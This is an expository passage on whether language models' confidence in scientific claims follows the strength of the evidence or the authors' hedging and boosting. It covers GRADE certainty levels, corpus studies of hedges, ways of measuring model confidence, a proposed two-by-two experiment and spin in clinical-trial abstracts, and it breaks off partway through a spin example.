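# Do Language Models Track the Quality of Scientific Evidence or the Wording of Its Authors?

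## Evidence strength, wording and model confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about scientific research and summarise it for doctors, students and the public. Their wording expresses more or less confidence in a claim, for example by calling a treatment effective or saying that it might help. That confidence is useful to readers if it reflects how well research supports the claim. It could instead depend on how firmly the original authors wrote, or on a feature that tends to accompany good research, such as topic or publisher.

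The confidence of authors' wording can differ from the strength of their evidence, as two invented examples show. In the first, a clinic gives ginger capsules to 18 people with migraine, who report fewer headaches a month later. The authors write that their study "demonstrates" that ginger prevents migraine. In the second, 60 hospitals randomly assign 12,000 patients with severe pneumonia to a new drug or a placebo. After 30 days, 8% of the patients on the drug and 10% of those on the placebo have died. The authors write that the drug "may reduce" deaths.

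A reader who judges by the evidence trusts the pneumonia trial far more. The ginger study has no untreated group to show how many people would have improved anyway, and people tend to seek treatment for migraine in a bad month and often have a better one afterwards. A reader who goes by the verbs trusts the ginger study more, because "demonstrates" is a booster, a word that strengthens commitment to a claim, while "may" is a hedge, a word that weakens it.

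### Trials, bias and the GRADE levels

The pneumonia study is a randomised trial. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, and a later difference in deaths points to the drug. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference because, with so many patients, a gap of two percentage points or more would occur in roughly one such trial in 8,000 if the drug did nothing. Researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability falls below a threshold, usually 5%. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter to patients.

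The threshold protects less well against false positives when researchers examine many results and report the best. A trial of a useless drug that tests 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant result. Trialists therefore name a primary outcome, the main result the trial is designed to measure, ideally before they see any data.

Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth, and even randomised trials can have such flaws. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) list the main ones for trials in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for writing medical reviews. Staff may be able to foresee which treatment the next patient will get, assessors may know which treatment each patient received, many patients may be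 lost during follow-up, and outcomes may be reported selectively.

GRADE is a widely used system for rating all the evidence on one outcome, rather than a single study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) keeps this rule. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, unexplained conflict between results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very severe. Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence, chiefly when the effect is very large. A series of treated patients with no comparison group, like the ginger study, is normally rated very low.

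The table below shows how *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of jaw-joint disorders, explains each level. It also shows the standard sentence that Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, recommend review authors use for a treatment with a moderate effect.

| GRADE level | Meaning | Standard sentence |
|---|---|---|
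| High | The true effect very probably lies close to the estimate | X reduces the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may differ substantially | X probably reduces the outcome |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | X may reduce the outcome |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the outcome |

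In a review that follows the guidance, "may reduce" means that the evidence is of low certainty, but the pneumonia paper in the opening example uses the same words to describe a strong result modestly. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, most of them specialists in review methods, and some found the low-certainty wording vague because readers could take "may" as "may or may not". A model trained on many reviews that follow the guidance might learn to treat "may" as a sign of weak evidence, and would then underestimate the strength of the pneumonia trial.

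### Study quality, evidence strength, claim strength and truth

Study quality is how well researchers designed, carried out and analysed a single study. Evidence strength is how well all the available evidence supports a claim. Claim strength is how firmly an author words the claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, and people may not yet know the answer. None of these four things guarantees any of the others.

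Study quality and evidence strength can differ, as research on bicycle helmets shows. The studies are observational, a design that GRADE initially rates as low certainty, but they found that the odds of a head injury with a helmet were about a third of the odds without one (odds ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.37). Schünemann and colleagues find that an effect of this size, with no obvious bias to explain it, suggests moderate certainty. They also describe the opposite case, in which 14 studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits but enrolled only 1,432 patients in total, and most had heavy sponsor involvement. Even if each team worked carefully, the combined result could be wrong if studies that found no benefit were never published.

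In an example from Santesso and colleagues, a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery found that uptake almost doubled (risk ratio 1.94), but the evidence was of low certainty. An author who wrote simply that free surgery increases uptake would be making a firm claim on weak evidence. Claim strength and study quality are also mismatched in both of the invented findings. Spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are, can create the same mismatch when the abstract of a sound trial overstates its results.

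Whether a claim is true is separate from all three. With a 5% significance threshold, about one in 20 flawless trials of a useless drug will show a significant difference by chance, and a careless study can reach the right answer. Claims that seem well supported can also be wrong. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 395 medical reversals, once-standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned, and gave each the high or moderate grade it had appeared to deserve beforehand. A true claim can also be worded weakly, as in "smoking may cause lung cancer", and the stronger "smoking causes lung cancer" is not an exaggeration. Confident language does not by itself show that a claim is overstated, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out.

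*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) uses a related distinction from the linguist Ken Hyland between three kinds of certainty. Epistemic certainty is how well evidence supports a claim, which corresponds to evidence strength. Linguistic certainty is how strongly a publication states the claim, which is claim strength. Social certainty is how widely other researchers accept the claim, and it has no counterpart among the four properties above. It matters for language models because an accepted claim presumably recurs across textbooks, news stories and encyclopaedias, and so in training data. The reversed medical practices were widely accepted until the trial that overturned them.

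Epistemic and linguistic certainty tend to go together because authors consider the strength of their evidence when they choose their words. The link is imperfect, but a model that relied on wording would often appear to rely on evidence.

### Measuring a model's confidence

Model confidence is how sure a model is of a claim. Researchers measure it in four main ways. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) applied all four to the same multiple-choice questions.

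Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it generates text. For a question with options A to D, Terranova and colleagues took the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. To measure consistency, they asked the model each question ten times; if eight answers were B, confidence was 0.8. For stated confidence, they had the model write a percentage beside its answer. Finally, they had it answer in a hedged sentence and converted the hedge into a probability. They based the conversion on ratings from seven to ten people per language, who marked the lowest and highest confidence that a sentence conveyed to them. For English sentences, the two marks were 23 percentage points apart on average, so a hedge corresponds to a range of probabilities.

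The confidence measures did not agree. A measure is well calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Across 23 open models and seven languages, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by consistency, hedged wording and then stated percentages. When some of the models wrote free answers instead of choosing a letter, wording was better calibrated than token probability, but both were poorly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for wording and 0.54 for token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that individual models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above their token probability on the same items.

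One cause of disagreement is that token probability reflects how predictable a string of text is in its context, which depends on format as well as content. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones (50 is chance, 100 is perfect), rose from 57 to 76. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

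Consistency has a different weakness, because a model can reliably repeat a memorised answer even when little related knowledge supports it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes answers, mostly about obscure facts, that agreed in more than 80% of samples but scored low on a test of consistency across neighbouring questions. Stated percentages and hedges are also generated text, so they reflect habits of phrasing. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, for example, the percentages clustered on multiples of five.

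All these tests used questions with known answers, but many scientific claims are unsettled. A model's confidence that a claim is true also differs from its rating of the evidence, since a claim can be probably true but poorly supported. Asking a model how likely a claim is to be true may therefore give a different result from asking how strong the evidence is. Instead of using the model's answers, some researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as evidence grade from the model's internal activations.

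### Claims recalled from training and claims read in the prompt

A scientific claim can reach a model through its training data or through the prompt. When a user asks whether ginger prevents migraine, the model may draw on papers, press releases and discussion of them from its training data. If the user pastes in an abstract, the prompt also contains the authors' wording and some description of the study. Researchers can change one word in a prompt and observe the effect, but they seldom know which versions of a claim were in the training data, or how often each appeared.

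What a model has memorised can also interfere with its use of the text it is given. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to stick to the memorised answer, and 17 of the models did so more often for countries that are mentioned more frequently. The phrasing of the question could matter more than model size or how often a country is mentioned. Changing the template shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. A document may also add little when the model already has an answer. *HealthContradict* (2025) tested medical questions and found that a correct document raised one biomedical model's accuracy by only 3.8 points over memory alone. If researchers rewrite the abstract of a famous trial and the model's confidence barely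 changes, the model may have relied on what it had memorised and ignored both the wording and the evidence. Researchers can guard against this by using invented findings or by measuring the model's confidence before it sees the abstract.

### Three hypotheses

Under the evidence hypothesis, a model's confidence increases with the quality of the studies and the strength of the evidence, regardless of the authors' wording. The model should therefore be more confident in the pneumonia trial than in the ginger study.

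Under the wording hypothesis, a model's confidence depends on how strongly a claim is worded. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) makes this plausible with an experiment outside science that put notes arguing for a wrong answer into a model's prompt. With the rest of the note fixed, assertive rather than hedged phrasing raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points, and by 27 when the note included a rationale. The experiment covered one model in one language, and the notes contained no studies to weigh, so it shows that tone can change answers but not what happens when tone and evidence conflict.

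The remaining hypothesis is that a model's confidence follows other features that vary with evidence or wording. Source is the best documented of these. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, attributing each version to an invented source. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users, though repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Topic may be another such feature. Thelwall found that hedges were less common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal than elsewhere, and suggested that a model might use topic as an indirect cue to certainty.

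The evidence on familiarity is less direct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models chose obscure or popular names, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure names to 0.03 for popular ones. Familiarity did not raise confidence in this study, but the models stayed about as confident when they chose popular names, even though those choices were nearly always wrong.

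Such correlates can produce results that seem to support the evidence hypothesis even if it is false. In Tayebi Arasteh's collection of clinical claims, almost all those with a very low grade came from one database of trial reports, and most of those with a high grade came from a list of medical reversals. A classifier that recognised only the style of each source would appear to recognise evidence strength. Source is a confound here because it varies with evidence strength and could explain the result instead.

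### The two-by-two design

An experimenter can separate the hypotheses by writing four abstracts about the invented pneumonia drug, varying the evidence and the wording independently. Two describe a randomised trial of 12,000 patients, and two describe 18 patients with no comparison group. Within each pair, one abstract concludes that the drug "reduces deaths" and the other that it "may reduce deaths". Everything else, including the journal, stays the same.

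| Abstract | If confidence follows evidence | If it follows wording | If it follows other correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, firm wording | High | High | Same in all four |
| Strong evidence, cautious wording | High | Low | Same in all four |
| Weak evidence, firm wording | Low | High | Same in all four |
| Weak evidence, cautious wording | Low | Low | Same in all four |

Careful authors use firm wording for strong evidence and cautious wording for weak evidence. The evidence and wording hypotheses make identical predictions for these two matched abstracts, so the mismatched abstracts are needed to tell the hypotheses apart. The mismatched abstracts are not enough alone, because if a model rates both at 60, evidence and wording may have equal effects that cancel out, or neither may have any effect.

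With all four ratings, we can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives 80 and 70 to the strong-evidence abstracts (firm, then cautious) and 60 and 50 to the weak ones. The evidence effect is the average for strong evidence minus the average for weak evidence, 75 − 55 = 20 points. The wording effect is the average for firm wording minus the average for cautious wording, 70 − 60 = 10 points. Another model might give 80, 80, 70 and 50, in the same order. Its average effects are also 20 and 10, but wording makes no difference when the evidence is strong and a 20-point difference when it is weak. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is worrying because firm wording raises the model's confidence when the evidence is weak, which is when readers most need caution.

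Equal ratings in all four cells fit the third hypothesis, but they also fit a model that gives everything the same score. To test whether source or topic affects the ratings, an experimenter has to vary each separately while keeping evidence and wording fixed. A large evidence effect may not show that the model understands the evidence. The strong abstract contains the words "randomised" and "12,000", and a model might respond to them as it would to a booster, without understanding why a control group matters. An experimenter can test for this with subtler changes, such as describing a trial that is still "randomised" but loses half its patients before the end.

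## What corpus studies show about hedging and evidence

A model that judges claims by their wording will be right about the evidence only as often as the wording matches it. Linguists and computer scientists have counted words in corpora, which are large collections of published text, to study how authors word their claims. Few of them set out to measure evidence, but their results indicate how much a reader could learn about a study from its hedges alone.

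### Why authors hedge

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972 for words that make things "more or less fuzzy". Most later work starts from Ken Hyland's studies of hedges in research articles. According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Hyland holds that authors hedge to be precise and cautious, and to anticipate objections. Hedging for precision connects hedges to evidence, since authors can write "may" when their data leave room for doubt.

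When scientists hedge to anticipate objections, how much they hedge depends on their audience as well as their data. In *Hedging in Scientific Articles as a Means of Classifying Citations*, Di Marco and Mercer (2004) retell Hyland's case of a scientist who proposed a radical explanation for a central process in her field. Her colleagues had a stake in the existing theory and might have dismissed her claim without considering it, so she filled the paper with hedges. She would presumably have needed fewer if the same data had supported the accepted theory.

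Authors also hedge to be polite. The linguist Greg Myers argued in 1989 that a new claim imposes on colleagues, who may have to give up a view of their own, and that a hedge softens the imposition by letting them judge the claim for themselves. Di Marco and Mercer also report that hedges were more common around citations than elsewhere in 985 biology articles, so authors seem to take particular care when they discuss other people's work.

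Journals can also require cautious wording. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of risk-factor research, the medical journal *JAMA* allows causal language only in reports of randomised trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. An author with strong observational evidence must then write "is associated with" even if nobody doubts that the relationship is causal.

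Some hedging is habit. A 2020 analysis on Oxford University Press's blog looked at about 1,000 articles and found that as "may", "might", "can" and "could" became more frequent, doubled hedges such as "could indicate" increased even faster. The blog compares this to people raising their voices in a noisy restaurant. A second hedge in a cautious article may therefore add little information to the first.

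### Counting hedges and rating certainty

The simplest way to measure hedging is to search a text for words on a list, but many of those words have other uses. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* gives two examples of "indicates". In one, an empty table cell indicates that the researchers did not use a particular search, which is a plain fact. In the other, the absence of a protein from certain cells indicates what a gene does, which is an inference. Yang and Guo (2025), in *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, searched for more than 200 expressions and read every match in context. For example, they counted "could" when it expressed a possibility, but not when it reported that software could not perform a task.

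Other researchers have people mark uncertain passages and then train a classifier on the marked text. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, describe several collections of such text, most of them biomedical, and cite an estimate that 11% of sentences in abstracts from MEDLINE, a large medical database, are speculative. If nearly nine in ten sentences are unhedged, readers can infer little about any one of them from its lack of a hedge.

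Readers also sense doubt where no listed hedge appears. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, collected 2,167 findings from abstracts and news stories and asked trained readers to rate how certain each sounded on a six-point scale. Across the 1,551 findings with a usable rating, the number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with lower perceived certainty, so hedge counts account for about 30% of the variation in perceived certainty (0.55 squared). The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", from the same data, expresses strong doubt without using any hedge from the list.

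The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the role of hedges. Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge, a far higher share than in ordinary text. When they trained a simple model that used only the hedging words, its predictions for new findings did not correlate with the ratings (r = −0.02), mainly because few of the new findings contained a hedge. A similar model that used every word reached 0.55, and SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, reached 0.63.

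Perceived certainty also depended on what the uncertainty was about. It dropped sharply when the uncertainty concerned whether something would happen or what people should do, but only slightly when it concerned a number. The hedge in "approximately 250 individuals," for example, has almost no bearing on the finding. Hedge counts are therefore only a rough measure of tone. All these ratings describe how certain a sentence sounds, since the readers did not assess the underlying studies.

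### Changes over time and differences between fields

If hedges closely reflected the quality of evidence, they would become rarer only when the evidence improved. Yang and Guo compared 240 articles from leading journals in four fields and three years, leaving out the abstracts. The table shows the number of hedges per 10,000 words.

| Field | 1960 | 1990 | 2020 | Change, 1960 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
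| Education | 143.8 | 125.2 | 88.1 | −39% |
| History | 132.6 | 114.2 | 84.3 | −36% |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 84.6 | 78.1 | −38% |
| Physics | 117.9 | 78.5 | 70.6 | −40% |

Boosters also declined, but by much less in engineering and physics. In 1960 hedges were more common than boosters in all four fields, but by 2020 boosters were more common in engineering and physics.

Other counts also show a decline in hedging. In the largest that Thelwall describes, *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) found a significant fall in hedges that express doubt in 2,652 articles published in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports a study of abstracts in which hedges made up almost one word in 100 in the 1950s and have nearly halved in frequency since. However, Yang and Guo cite an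 earlier comparison of articles from 1965 to 2015 in which hedges declined in applied linguistics and sociology but increased in biology and electrical engineering.

Better evidence could explain part of the decline, since samples have grown and methods have improved in many fields. Yao and colleagues suggest instead that authors drop hedges to promote their work, noting that hedges fell as the language of papers became more positive. That is weak support, because any two things that change steadily over 25 years will correlate. The table is more persuasive because historians and physicists rely on very different evidence, and it is unlikely that both kinds improved by the amount needed to remove almost 40% of the hedges. A shared change of style is a simpler explanation.

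Fields also differ in how firmly their authors write. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) applied the SciBERT model from Pei and Jurgens to the concluding sentences of more than 20 million abstracts. Authors in physics, mathematics, computer science, engineering, materials science and chemistry wrote more firmly on average than those in biology, psychology, sociology and economics, and biologists wrote least firmly. Some of this must reflect evidence, since a mathematician who has proved a theorem has no reason to hedge it. But it would be odd to conclude that biologists have weaker evidence than sociologists.

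Hedging also varies by region and language. In the same data, authors at Western institutions used the least certain wording, and authors in Eastern Europe and Central Asia used the most certain. Yang and Guo cite a comparison in which business-management articles in English contained significantly more hedges than those in Spanish. Thelwall lists similar contrasts, including more hedging in German than in Chinese articles on applied linguistics. A reader who treated each hedge as a sign of weak evidence would rate English papers lower for following the conventions of their language.

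A paper's field can also be a confound. In a corpus that mixed mathematics with psychology, firm wording would tend to accompany strong evidence even if hedging were unrelated to the strength of evidence within either field.

### The same result in different places

The evidence for a paper's main result is the same in every section, so if one section states the result more firmly than another, something other than the evidence must explain the difference. Thelwall looked for such differences in eight journals published by MDPI. He gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to identify the main result and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 articles had all three sections and a score for each.

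The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the eight journals. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the three sections scored about the same. Thelwall concludes that a model with access only to abstracts could become overconfident about findings. Training experiments can examine this possibility more directly.

Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones. He argues that this was unnecessary because he wanted to know how a language model reads the sections. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the ratings cannot establish that authors wrote more cautiously in their discussions. The model could identify which section it was rating and gave all three scores in one answer, so the scores may partly reflect a general association between discussions and caution. It had also processed the whole article, and might rate an abstract differently if given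 nothing else. Giving the model each section separately, without its heading, would address both problems. A study of Spanish business journals that Thelwall cites provides some support for the idea that discussions are more cautious, since it found more hedges in introductions and discussions than in methods and conclusions.

The body of a paper can be as bold as its abstract. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* examined 185 claims from research on the inner workings of AI models. It ranked each claim and each method on a three-step scale: finding a pattern, showing what happens after an intervention, and showing what would have happened otherwise. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so the paper attributes the mismatch between wording and method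 to the way the field usually phrases its claims, rather than to the shortness of abstracts.

Wording changes again when other people repeat a finding. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who paraphrased hedged claims from the literature often left out the hedges. Pei and Jurgens found the opposite in news stories. They matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports of the same findings, and the news versions sounded less certain on average, partly because journalists replaced exact figures with words such as "roughly". *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cited and found that the strength of causal wording differed in 27.2% of statements. A mismatch is not always an error, since guideline writers may know of further evidence, but it means that one study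 can reach readers, and a model's training data, in both stronger and weaker wording.

### Causal wording and study design

A more direct test compares what authors claim with what their study could show. In an observational study, people who take a supplement may differ from those who do not in diet, income or health. Cautious authors therefore usually write that the supplement "is associated with" fewer heart attacks, rather than making the causal claim that it "reduces" them.

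*Causal Language in Observational Studies (2025)* used a trained classifier to find causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from the abstracts of observational studies. The classifier counted words such as "increase" and "effective in" as causal. It grouped "may increase" with correlational claims because earlier research had found that general readers often cannot tell the two apart. *Position (2024)*, a paper on methods for studying causes, lists similar results from earlier work: 31% of observational papers in four obesity and nutrition journals, and about 32% of some 38,000 observational studies in the PubMed database.

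Other counts are higher. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. Another review, *Watch your language*, gives its results for 60 studies: 48% used causal language throughout, 20% used it inconsistently and 32% avoided it. The percentages depend on how much of each paper the researchers read and on what they count as causal.

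These figures are not rates of exaggeration, because observational studies can support causal claims. The studies of bicycle helmets are observational, for example, and the claim that helmets prevent head injuries is well supported. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018), expert reviewers judged both the wording and how strongly each study supported a causal conclusion. They considered the language too strong in 34% of the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015, and in 48% of media articles about those studies. Widely shared studies may use stronger language than average, so the 34% rate may not apply to medical research in general.

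*Watch your language* compared causal wording across study designs in 200 observational veterinary studies. Such wording was common and did not appear to differ substantially between designs, so a reader could not have used it to find the better ones. It even occurred in studies that had not specified a cause and an outcome to investigate.

Causal wording may be more useful for telling observational studies from randomised trials, but the studies above do not report how often trials use it. If every trial made a causal claim, 31% of observational studies did, and a reader met equal numbers of each, a causal conclusion would come from a trial 76% of the time (1 ÷ 1.31). This is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably lower because many trials find no effect to claim and observational studies outnumber trials.

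Study design is only one part of study quality. Pei and Jurgens compared wording with a rough measure of overall quality, the journal's impact factor (how often other papers cite its articles). Across 265,758 findings from 55,178 abstracts, wording was firmest in the journals with the lowest impact, even after they controlled for field and the standing of the authors. They suggest that stricter peer review makes authors word their claims more precisely. If so, hedges would be a sign of better-checked work. However, impact factor is a poor guide to the quality of any single study. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, since Shao and Sourati concluded that journals in physics, psychology and sociology slightly favoured firmer wording.

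### Overstated claims in machine-learning papers

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared claims with the evidence inside the same paper. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Eight language models picked out the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim first from the paper alone and then again with each peer reviewer's comments, which raised the scores by only 0.028 on average.

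Two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise rated a sample of 30 claims. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with the models' scores (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the sample was small compared with the full set of more than 10,000 claims. James and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best one's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the average score, up from 0.43 before training.

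Claims with higher overstatement scores contained more expressions of certainty about probability ("guaranteed"), extent ("completely") and exact numbers. They contained slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate", which appear on standard lists of boosters. Hedges were uncommon whatever the score, so their absence would not have identified the overstated claims.

The scoring method may have produced some of these patterns. James and colleagues told the models to look for exaggerated wording, so a strong word could have raised a score by itself. In a demonstration, they compared two versions of a claim about the same paper's evidence. A version with "formally prove" scored 0.85, and a version in which observations "suggest" a more modest conclusion scored 0.1. The difference is appropriate, because the paper contained no formal proof. But the demonstration did not vary the evidence,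 so a scorer that ignored it and penalised bold words would have produced similar results. Ruling that out would require a paper that did contain a proof.

### How much a hedge can reveal

None of these studies reports how often authors hedge strong and weak evidence in otherwise similar papers. If the difference is moderate, a reader can infer little from a hedge. Suppose authors hedge 60% of 1,000 weak studies and 40% of 1,000 strong ones. Of the 1,000 hedged studies, 600 would be weak and 400 strong, so a reader who assumed that every hedged study was weak would be wrong 40% of the time.

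| | Weak studies | Strong studies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Unhedged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 unhedged studies, 600 are strong. A reader who sees no hedge should therefore raise the probability that a study is strong from 0.5 to 0.6. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of a hedge would have an AUROC of 0.6.

Information theory expresses the same result in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Before looking at the wording, the reader is one bit short of knowing whether the study is strong. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is

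−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

The hedge gives the reader about 0.03 bits of information, or 3% of what they need to tell a weak study from a strong one. If authors hedged 90% of weak studies and 10% of strong ones, it would give 0.53 bits.

Six independent cues of the original strength, all pointing the same way, would raise the probability that a study is strong from 0.5 to 0.92. But hedges within one article are not independent, as the Oxford University Press analysis suggests, so six hedges by a cautious writer would be much weaker evidence than six independent cues. The share of studies that are strong also matters. If only one study in five is strong, an unhedged study has just a 0.27 probability of being strong, and a reader who trusted every unhedged claim would usually be wrong.

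### Vocabularies tied to evidence by rule

In some documents, cautious words have meanings that the writers agreed on in advance. GRADE's standard sentences, for example, use set words for the certainty of the evidence and separate words for the size of the effect, so a treatment that "may result in a large reduction" has a large estimated effect and weak evidence behind it. If strong and weak evidence were equally common and reviewers always followed the rule, the choice between a plain verb and "may" would give one full bit of information about the strength of the evidence, more than 30 times as much as the hedge in the invented example.

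The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses two scales. The first rates confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors base this rating on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much different lines of evidence agree. The second scale is for findings they can give a probability.

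| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's 2021 report, for example, describes human influence as "very likely" (at least 90% probable) the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. It also expresses "low confidence" in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones. That phrase describes the evidence and does not mean that a trend is improbable.

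To interpret these terms correctly, readers must know which vocabulary a text uses. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% in an IPCC report. In a GRADE review, it means moderate certainty, as "probably" does, and has no numerical definition. In an ordinary paper, its meaning depends on the author. The IPCC italicizes its defined terms to distinguish them from everyday uses of the same words, but plain-text copies lose the italics.

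## Spin in the abstracts of clinical trials

Hedges and boosters change how firmly an author states a result. Authors also choose which results to report, and these choices can mislead readers even when every sentence is accurate. *Misrepresentation and Distortion of Research in Biomedical Literature* describes spin as a way to distort science reporting "without actually lying". Spin can be unintentional, and outsiders can rarely tell whether an author meant to mislead, misunderstood the statistics or copied common practice.

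Most research on spin examines randomised trials in which the primary outcome was not statistically significant. In these trials, raters can check whether the abstract reports the primary outcome and whether the conclusion agrees with it. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) was the first systematic count. It defined spin as reporting that presents the treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distracts readers from that outcome.

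### Three types of spin

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) sorted 39 forms of spin into three types in *A New Classification of Spin in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*. They designed the classification for reviews that combine many studies, but 26 of the forms can also occur in other research, including single trials.

Misleading reporting omits or obscures information that readers need. For example, the abstract of one review did not mention that only 8 of its 36 trials contributed to the main analysis.

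Misleading interpretation, also called inappropriate interpretation, means drawing a conclusion that the results do not support. A review of albumin, a protein given to seriously ill patients, called it safe because the increase in deaths was not statistically significant. The estimated increase was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% decrease to a 28% increase, so the data could not rule out serious harm.

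Inappropriate extrapolation means applying a result to patients, treatments or outcomes that the study did not cover. An author might conclude that a drug improves a disease because it improved a laboratory measurement, or recommend one drug based on a review of its whole class.

Strong wording is a minor part of this scheme. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, which applies the same three types to health news, lists "linguistic spin" as one form of misleading reporting. Yavchitz and colleagues also asked 122 members of Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews, to rank 21 forms of spin in abstracts by how likely they were to distort a reader's interpretation. Unsupported recommendations for clinical practice ranked first, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting of favourable results. The members ranked short descriptions,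 not real abstracts, so the order reflects expert opinion rather than a measured effect on readers.

### One abstract in two versions

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a clinical trial next to a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The trial compared two drugs, here called A and B, in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again.

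The hazard ratio, the rate of progression on drug A divided by the rate on drug B, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). The data were compatible with a rate from 26% lower to 14% higher on drug A, so the trial did not show that either drug was better.

| | Original abstract | Rewritten abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
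| Time to treatment failure | Not reported | No significant difference (P = .69) |
| Deaths | Not reported | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Duration of response | Significantly longer with A; medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months in patients who responded | Significantly longer with A; no medians |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective" and is "an additional treatment option" | A was "not more effective" |

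The original abstract first presents a non-significant difference as proof that the drugs are equal, which is misleading interpretation. To show that a drug is no worse than another, researchers normally decide in advance how large a disadvantage they would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes it. The abstract gives no such limit, and the interval reaches 1.14, so drug A could be somewhat worse.

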